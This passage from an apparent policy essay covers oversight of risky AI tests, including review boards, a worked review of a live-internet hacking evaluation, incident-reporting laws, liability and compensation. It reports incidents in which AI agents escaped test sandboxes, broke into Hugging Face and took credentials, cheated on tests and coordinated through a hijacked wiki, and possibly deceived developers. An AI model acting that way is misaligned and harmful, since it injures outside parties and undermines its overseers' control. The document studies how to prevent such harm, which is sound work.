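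An audit under this plan would expire when its assumptions stopped being true, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. This suits AI much better than an annual audit. But an auditor only issues an opinion, and somebody else has to act on it. Several contributors work for organisations that do or would do such audits, including METR, though that doesn't make them wrong about the need for audits.

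In a September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. METR's October arrangement with Anthropic puts the idea into practice, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised something similar. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access but not for authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank cannot end the supervision.

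Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, favours a standards body. Common standards would ease the race between developers, because each would know what its rivals had to do before a test. But the standards would achieve little unless someone also reviewed experiments for compliance and could refuse permission to developers that fell short.

Hashim and colleagues explain that three bills in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before internal use.

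| Proposal | What triggers a review | Power over a test | Who chooses the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board for experiments | A plan for a risky test | Can refuse, if the company or a law gives it that power | The company, or several together |
| Containment levels | The model's abilities and what it can reach | Blocks tests that lack the required containment | Depends on who enforces the levels |
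| Frontier AI auditing | Regular audits, releases, serious incidents | Reports only | The company, with safeguards against shopping around |
| Embedded evaluators | None needed; they are there all the time | Can object and publish | The company |
| Standards body | A breach of the standard | None without an enforcer | Depends on its founders |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use or release | Emergency halts; can also limit AI research | Government |
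| MONITOR Act | Release | Mostly indirect, by refusing approval | Independent organisations test, government decides |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Set by the evaluation regime | Can block dangerous models | Independent organisations test, government decides |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because it applies before a model is released. But the danger may arise during evaluation, before internal use. The bill's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately and might stop a test that was already going wrong, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months to take effect.

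An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would also have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That threshold would have been far too high for the tests of 2026. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was not a catastrophe, and neither was even the intrusion at Hugging Face. A reviewer has to be able to stop an experiment over much less serious harm.

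### The case against

There may not be enough people able to do independent reviews. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents, and anything it doesn't reach to go unexamined. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace.

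I think the objection is right about auditing a company but weaker about reviewing a test. A competent network engineer can check in an afternoon or so whether a sandbox is closed, and there are many more network engineers than experts on AI deception. Reviewers would also have few developers to cover. The institute counts roughly five at the frontier and suggests that, with so few, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

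Secrecy is a harder problem. Companies worry that evaluators will carry valuable methods to rivals. NetChoice, a technology lobby group, told the Washington Examiner in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that auditing under a draft of the bill could endanger trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since the details that make a model valuable are often relevant to its risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that using borrowed laptops and working on site can address much of this concern. A reviewer of a test also needs less secret information than an auditor, because she has to know what the model can reach and what happens if it tries, but not its architecture.

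Some tests also can't be held up for a committee. Anthropic's runs number well over 100,000, and a board that met monthly would be far too slow. Instead of reviewing each run, the board could approve an environment and a class of task, with the approval lapsing when the model, the network or the task changed. This would still cause some delay, but a few days seems reasonable for a test with open internet access and the model's refusals removed.

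I worry more about capture than about any of these. The company picks its evaluator, controls its access and can decline to renew its contract, and METR's own footnote shows how this affects careful evaluators who refuse payment. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, standard terms so that a company can't shop for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend legal protection for outside evaluators, which would help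 those who work without a company's invitation.

Government review can also be biased for or against particular companies. Before the June order, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that involving officials in decisions about early access could let an administration punish companies it was in conflict with. The Decoder points out that the mandatory testing OpenAI wants would favour large, well-funded companies over cheaper Chinese competitors. Requiring reviewers to publish their refusals and reasons would leave less room for both kinds of bias, and developers should be able to appeal refusals.

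Independent review might stop useful safety tests, and the whole review process should be designed with that objection in mind. A board may be too cautious because it gets blamed when an experiment goes wrong but hardly ever when a danger goes undiscovered. If the board refuses a test, the refusal therefore has to count against releasing the model too, or the developer may sell the model untested. This rule gives the developer a reason to design a safer version of the test, and the reviewer a reason to help.

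### Before a live-internet evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network as well as a skilled human. The developer plans 1,000 runs against a mock network, with the model's refusals off and open internet access so that the model can look things up and download tools.

The reviewer first asks what the developer will do differently depending on the result. For example, a developer that plans to add stronger safeguards if the model succeeds should first run the test offline, with the common tools and manuals copied onto a local server. If the model breaks in without the internet, the developer knows it needs the safeguards and can cancel the live test. Live access might provide useful information only if the model fails offline.

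If the model does fail, the developer must give the reviewer a list of the specific sites the model needs, like the scope a hired security tester gets, and someone else checks the list. The model may download from the listed sites, but the network blocks everything else, including messages, forms and uploads to those sites.

Next, an engineer who did not build the environment tries to escape it, and tries again whenever the set-up changes. She also looks for ways that one run could affect another, because OpenAI's agents found each other through a shared store of software packages.

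The reviewer then reads the instructions to check that they state the limits as orders and that everything in them is true. The reviewer also checks that a person has shown that each exercise can be solved. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident.

The reviewer should not accept July's count, in which six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs went wrong, as a failure rate, even if the developer cites it as evidence that accidents are very rare. As BTW Media argues, those runs used different models and settings, so the average is a poor guide to the next test. In AISI's test, 10 of 122 runs included something unsanctioned. Even a small risk adds up over many runs, just as it does over many actors. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching an outsider, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent runs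 does so is about 63%.

Based on that calculation, the reviewer limits the first batch to 20 runs, which carry a risk of about 2% at the same odds, and requires someone to read the records before the next batch. A named person watches while the model is running and can cut the connection without asking anyone. The developer must demonstrate this once on a harmless run before the real runs begin. It must also show that its records would identify anyone the model reached and that it has a way to contact them.

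The reviewer should refuse the plan's request for open internet access and approve the offline test immediately. If the offline test does not answer the question, the developer can resubmit the live version with the list of sites and the engineer's findings. The approval ends if the developer switches to a stronger model during the experiment.

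## Notice, incident reporting and compensation

A test can affect people outside the company even after a careful reviewer has approved it. Those people need to know what happened, and they may need money to repair the damage. In 2026 AI developers had few clear legal duties to notify or compensate them, so the companies mostly decided what affected organisations learned and when.

An experimenter can announce a test before it starts, warn the people it has harmed, report to an authority and inform the public. These duties need different deadlines and amounts of detail. A company whose password has leaked needs to know within hours, even if the explanation is incomplete. An authority can wait longer for a fuller account, and it can keep confidential any details that would be dangerous to publish.

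### Announcing a test beforehand

Drug companies used to publish their successful trials and withhold many of the others. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children and teenagers, which had found signs of suicidal behaviour and little benefit. That September, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had entered in a public register before the first patient joined. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American government's register, rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000.

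An entry in a clinical trial registry gives the treatment, the kind of patient and the outcome that the researchers plan to measure. Outsiders can then notice when a result never appears, or when the researchers report a more flattering outcome than the planned one.

In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and told sponsors to post their results, normally within a year of collecting the main data. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of the trials that were due. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had never collected one. The editors had more success because researchers badly wanted to publish in their journals, and the editors could refuse them.

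A register of risky AI tests could list the model, whether its refusals are turned off, what it can reach, the dates of the test and a staffed telephone number. It would have helped Hugging Face, which knew by 16 July that an AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was. With a list of the hacking tests then running, Hugging Face could have called the few developers running them. Publishing the entries immediately would reveal to rivals what a company is working on, and might let criminals pass off real attacks as tests. A national computer emergency team could keep the entries confidential and publish them some months later.

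### Warning the people harmed

Breach laws were not designed for an attacker who might be willing to disclose the attack. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that a hacked organisation has the same duties to notify others whether a person or an AI agent broke in, while the attacker's legal position is less clear. A hacked company may therefore have to notify its regulator and customers, but the developer whose model did the hacking has no equally clear duty to notify the company.

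OpenAI's response to the Medicare breach shows what happens when a developer has to decide for itself when to disclose an incident. Smalley and Greig report that the company did not publicly mention the breach until Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it on 23 September. OpenAI apologised to Australia six days later. It promised to help the country work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents, and sent its chief strategy officer to appear before parliament.

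OpenAI's wish to give a full account was a fair reason to take time over its report but a poor reason to delay a warning. By mid-August, the company could have told Services Australia which server one of its models had run commands on and when, and that it did not yet know what the model had taken, and the agency could have started changing passwords the same day.

### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning TWA's.

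The Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up in 1976, fills that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, pays for the system but does not run it. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the agency will normally waive the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must still report accidents immediately to federal investigators. People have filed more than two million reports.

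In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw forbidden internet access, an incident similar to the United near miss. A warning to other developers then might have led them to check their connections.

The aviation reporting system would need changes before it suited AI. Removing names from reports protects a pilot among hundreds of thousands, but with about five developers at the frontier, everyone would guess who had filed one. The promise to waive penalties would therefore matter more than anonymity. The waiver should cover only fines, since a developer that promptly reports a break-in still owes the victim the cost of cleaning up. The system also depends on somebody noticing the near miss, and Anthropic did not know about its own until it searched its records in July.

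### Self-driving cars and the Cruise crash

California lets companies test self-driving cars among pedestrians who never agreed to take part and can avoid the tests only by staying indoors. Instead of requiring their consent, the state puts conditions on the company. In 2023 a company needed a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public. It had to show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It also had to report every collision within ten days and report each year how often its cars' software had needed a human to take over. Another state body, the Public Utilities Commission, decided whether the company could charge passengers. San Francisco's officials complained that the cars were blocking fire engines, but the city had no veto, and in August 2023 the commission approved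 paid rides at all hours.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

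Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The department said it saw video only up to the first stop and learned about the dragging later from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, that a bad internet connection had interrupted it in some of the meetings with regulators, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. The company also left it out of its first written report to the federal road safety regulator and its statements to journalists.

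The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. Over the following year, it agreed to pay $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to the federal regulator and $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

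The permit gave California most of its power over Cruise. General Motors could easily afford the fines of about $2.1 million, but Cruise could not do business in the state without permission to drive. An AI developer needs no permit to run a hacking test, so regulators have no similar power over it. The crash also shows why regulators need the original records. Cruise could omit the worst fact because it controlled the account, and another agency happened to correct it. OpenAI likewise controlled the account when it gave Services Australia an assurance about credentials, which it later had to change.

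### Which AI laws required a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that these reports go to the governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

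An incident can qualify in four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
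- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply these definitions to the Hugging Face case. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only deception could have made the incident reportable. The models may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information, or they may simply have used every means available. In July, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

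Arnold and Llerena think the condition about testing was arguably met, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not to see whether models would deceive it or attack a real company. KQED instead reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, since the exclusion requires a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an intrusion with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties, even if it shows that models can now attack companies unaided. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably did not require a report.

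The other incidents of 2026 fit California's definition even less well. The false tip to the Philadelphia police hurt nobody and did not deceive Anthropic, and AISI tests other organisations' models but is not a frontier developer itself.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way, and New York allows only 72 hours to report one. But *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) gives January 2027 as the date the RAISE Act takes effect, so the act could not have applied to anything in 2026. In *Five Things*, the newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026) says the original bill would have required a report of the Hugging Face incident, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that part removed. The original wording covered a critical failure of technical controls only if the failure provided demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.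 OpenAI could still have disputed that the incident met this condition, but that would have been harder to argue.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". To qualify, an incident must lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Hugging Face intrusion does not clearly fit any of these categories.

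A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explains how developers can comply. It sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved: two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes cyberattacks, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI could have objected that the prototype mainly responsible was never on the European market, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was a commercial model. The AI Office could not have punished a late report in July because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

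| Rule | Deadline for first report | Recipient | Did it cover the Hugging Face intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | State office | No, not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | AI Office | Doubtful |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office | Probably, but not yet enforceable |

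When US state laws do require a developer to report an incident, the report needs to include little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list what else a government would want to know, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, whether staff had seen earlier warning signs, and how long staff took to regain control.

Their main criticism is that a developer has to know too much before the duty to report begins. It may need weeks of investigation to decide whether a model "deceived" it, but the report is meant to start that investigation. They would have developers report anything unexpected, any sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and any security failure. Regulators could update the list, demand further details and warn companies with the same weakness. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments,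 because a developer that only has to report what its assessments find may do less assessment.

One proposal to limit the burden of reporting is to let developers report many events periodically, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, or send a short notice first and the details later. A periodic report may be enough for a regulator studying trends, but Hugging Face needed to know sooner because the agents had taken its credentials.

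Several federal proposals would change what triggers a report. One draft, the Great American AI Act, would require reports even when no harm has occurred, but it drops the category for models that deceive their developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about security breaches, safety incidents and dangerous capabilities. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies preserve technical records for investigators, which would also help victims.

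Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties to report major incidents to the Commerce Department and to undergo regular outside review. Reviewers would have to report imminent dangers of the most serious kinds within 72 hours. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. That would spare companies from filing several sets of forms, but it would not be worthwhile if the federal definition of an incident were narrower than the states' already narrow one.

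### What the public learned

No law in force required developers to tell the public about these incidents. In September Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a communally edited German website earlier in the year and used it as a message board while cheating on tests. OpenAI had known for weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the episode the day after Reuters revealed it and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The industry did lack a clear standard, but OpenAI could have told the site's editors without one.

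The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has powers that do not depend on the AI laws. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry into possible breaches of consumer protection law, and wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and force changes to its models.

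The FTC can subpoena records that a company would leave out of a voluntary account, which is roughly what California lacked in its first meeting with Cruise. But the agency protects consumers, and neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police were harmed as customers of the company responsible. The FTC can more easily act on a false promise, such as a developer advertising safeguards it didn't have. It also has limited power to win money for victims, especially since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, and much of the information it collects may stay confidential.

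### Why hacking laws fit badly

Computer-misuse law depends on what a person intended, so it is hard to apply to a company whose model broke into a computer system on its own. Accusing the company of aiding a crime or conspiring to commit one would not solve the problem, because both offences normally require a deliberate choice to take part, as Just Security explains.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may offer a way around this. One part of the Act punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world could count as reckless. Another part lets victims sue. Cohen and colleagues cite the conviction of Robert Morris, who released a self-replicating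 program in 1988 that spread through university and military computers, and a civil case in which Porsche's remote software update allegedly damaged a customer's car.

The argument has a gap, because recklessness is enough only for the damage and the access itself still has to be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even though he did not mean to crash them, and Porsche meant to update the car. OpenAI did not mean its models to enter Hugging Face at all. A victim's lawsuit under the same Act has the same difficulty, since somebody must have broken the Act first. Ryan Calo, the law professor who debated Meyer, told AFP that a criminal case was unlikely to succeed, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

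Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether the UK Parliament should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real harm online. In the United States, a bipartisan group of senators wants both criminal and civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. An offence of reckless testing would fit the 2026 cases better than broadening the meaning of "intentionally", and it would cover people's actual decision to run the test.

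### Proving carelessness

Victims have a better chance under civil law, because they can claim for negligence without showing that anyone meant harm. They have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a loss the law recognises.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed carelessness as a formula. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the chance of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Skipping the precaution is negligent if:

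B < P × L

Suppose it costs $1,000 to have an engineer check that a test network is closed. If skipping the check creates a 1 in 100 chance of a break-in costing $500,000, the expected loss is $5,000, and skipping it is negligent. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $500, and the developer has a defence. Whether the developer was negligent therefore depends largely on how likely an escape seemed beforehand.

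Before July 2026, a developer could argue that no court had ever dealt with such an escape. Calo told AFP that later defendants will find this argument harder to make, since it should not be difficult to prove that an incident was foreseeable "now that it's begun to happen". OpenAI had more warning than most because of the leak in May and the unexplained breakdown in July.

Outsiders know about those warnings mainly because OpenAI disclosed them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but the victim first has to know whom to sue and be able to pay for the case. Cohen and her colleagues advise companies to record each decision to remove a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved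 it, because the record can help them defend themselves. If the decision was a bad one, the record would also help an injured outsider.

Even a victim with good evidence may recover little. American courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial losses, meaning those without injury or physical damage. Much of what victims lost in the 2026 incidents was staff time. A volunteer who spends an evening dealing with an agent's malicious code is unlikely to find a lawyer who will take a case over so small a loss.

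Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make such claims easier by helping third parties sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would then have to produce the evidence, but this requirement alone would not compensate anyone.

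### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Under the usual American test, the activity must be uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Whoever profits from such an activity has to pay for its accidents, including unavoidable ones.

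Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI this way. He makes the case in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview about using tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to reduce catastrophic risk. After the Hugging Face intrusion, he pointed out that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken in while doing the company's work. The law doesn't yet treat an AI agent as an employee, so a company can escape that liability by giving the same job to an AI agent.

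Hashim's *The AI slowdown is coming* summarises a July proposal by Weil to hold AI developers to rules like those for people who keep wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger pays for the injuries it causes even if the cage was sound, whereas a dog's owner traditionally pays only if the owner was careless or the dog was known to be dangerous. After the summer of 2026, developers would find it hard to argue that they did not know their models might be dangerous.

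Courts would have to stretch the existing test to cover most AI incidents, since stolen data is not physical harm. It is also doubtful that every use of a powerful model is abnormally dangerous. A hacking test with the model's refusals turned off and access to the live internet comes much closer than a customer asking for help with a spreadsheet. A rule limited to such tests would be easier to defend. In *Advanced AI is ultrahazardous. Let's treat it that way*, Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School makes a modest case for the broader rule. He accepts that it would not calm fears of extinction, but thinks it suits a world where models mostly do office work and occasionally hack someone.

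The most common objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. LawAI, the institute that published Arnold and Llerena's analysis, replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is weaker for safety tests than for products, because the whole public benefits when a test reveals a danger, while the developer would bear the entire cost of any accident. Developers might therefore run too few tests. Governments could help fund the most valuable ones, but they should not make Hugging Face subsidise them.

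Liability can also discourage developers from finding and disclosing harm. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models attacked had not noticed the attacks, and they could never have sued if Anthropic had not searched its records and told them. Under strict liability without a duty to report, developers would save money by not searching. The law would therefore have to require them to keep records and notify victims, and penalise concealment more heavily than the accident.

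The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would combine reporting with liability. Hashim and colleagues describe a rule that would make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways the developers did not intend. This would cover Hugging Face without requiring proof that the model or anyone at OpenAI had a guilty mind. The bill would also require incident reports, impose civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors are still taking advice on the text and will have to settle whether taking reasonable care is a defence and whether an organisation can claim for its staff's time.

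Victims currently have to bargain for compensation. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that his company would not sue for now, but he asked OpenAI for complete records of what its agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. By the end of July, OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A famous technology company can make such a demand in public, but the volunteer on GitHub could not expect much from doing the same.

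### Setting money aside in advance

American rules on medical research only require researchers to tell participants whether compensation for injuries is available, so a study can lawfully offer none. The European Union requires its member states to have a system, such as insurance, for compensating people injured in clinical trials. Germany requires insurance that pays regardless of fault, with cover of at least €500,000 per participant for death or permanent disability.

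A promise of compensation is worth little if the sponsor cannot pay. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill within hours of receiving TGN1412, an experimental antibody. TeGenero, the small German company that developed it, reportedly had insurance of £2 million for the trial and was insolvent by the summer. The volunteers had to pursue further payments through lawyers. It was known who had been injured and by which drug, but a bystander harmed by an AI test may have to establish alone that the test affected them and which system was involved.

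Nuclear power is closer to AI because its accidents mostly hurt outsiders. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of each large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. In a serious accident, owners cannot defend themselves by arguing that they took reasonable care. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers were paying evacuated families' living costs within days, long before anyone had settled who was to blame.

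Each nuclear plant owner pays for the others' accidents, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, the industry had set up its own inspection body. A similar cost-sharing pool among AI developers would have given them all a reason to check the contractor whose environments failed at three companies. But the pool might also let established developers set terms that keep new rivals out, so a regulator should approve its rules.

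The compensation pool for AI could start small. California asked companies testing self-driving cars to show that they could pay $5 million, and a similar sum would have covered many of the clean-up costs of 2026. If outsiders could show that a developer's agent had entered their systems, the pool would reimburse their reasonable costs without a lawsuit. Developers would still contest larger claims in court.

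### When no payment is possible

Compensation fails if the harm is large enough. A company can lose no more than it owns, so one worth $500 billion that causes $10 trillion of damage would bear at most a twentieth of the cost. Japan required the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant to carry ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation after the 2011 disaster has passed ¥10 trillion, and the company could pay only because the government kept it solvent. Money would also be no remedy if an accident killed most of the people it harmed or destroyed the courts.

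A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without requiring victims to prove negligence or a defect. But companies are least likely to be able to pay for harm on that scale, so even the harshest liability rule can leave victims uncompensated in the worst cases. The bill also would not have helped Hugging Face.

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident happens. Suppose a type of test has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident that costs $1 million. It also has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $5 trillion, which nobody could pay. The risk of catastrophe adds $500,000 to the expected cost of each test, but courts could never collect that through ordinary damages. They could collect it by adding $50 million in punitive damages for each smaller accident,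 since $500,000 divided by 0.01 is $50 million. The developer would then face the full expected cost of its test while it was still solvent.

The calculation is sound, but courts would struggle to use it. Nobody knows the chance of catastrophe to within a factor of ten, and the damages rise in proportion to that chance. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages. Here they would be fifty times. Legislatures could instead set fixed charges for dangerous near misses or require insurance, which would at least give insurers a reason to inspect the sandbox. But insurers cap their payouts, and money can't compensate people who have been killed. If an experiment could plausibly cause a catastrophe, an agreement that nobody will run it would better protect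 the people exposed.

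## Moratoria and non-use agreements in other sciences

Scientists and governments have several times agreed not to run an experiment or use a technology while they were still unsure how dangerous it was. These agreements differ in how firmly they bind people. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he put the experiment off. Because Berg paused on his own, he needed nobody's agreement, but he could have changed his mind at any time, and no other laboratory had promised to hold off.

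In a moratorium, several actors agree to pause an activity for a set time or until certain conditions hold, and they expect to resume it. Parties to a non-use agreement promise not to run or deploy something, without assuming the promise will end. A legal ban also binds people who never agreed to it, because a government can punish them for violating it.

People use terms like "moratorium" loosely. Many calls for a "moratorium" on gene-edited babies are about a practice that dozens of countries already ban. A funder can also halt research by withholding money, as the American government did when it paused funding for some pathogen research, but this stops only researchers who need that money.

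### Asilomar

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to pause two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signers asked for care with a third type, putting animal DNA into bacteria, and did not ask for limits on other experiments. They wanted the pause to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules spreading.

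About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required stronger containment and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments remained off limits. The conference statement became the basis for the NIH guidelines of 1976, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

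No breach of the seven-month pause came to light. The scientists had given up little, they expected to get it back soon, and many of them depended on public grants. Some also feared that politicians would write stricter rules if they didn't write their own. Outsiders would have had trouble spotting a breach, though, because the work needed only an ordinary laboratory. In 1977, when the pause was over and the work had commercial value, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, broke the NIH guidelines by using a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The public found out months later from a journalist.

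### The bird flu pause

Two teams that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets faced a public outcry before they published their results. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make the virus spread more easily among mammals. They continued to study viruses found in nature. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and for governments to review their rules. They needed much more than 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

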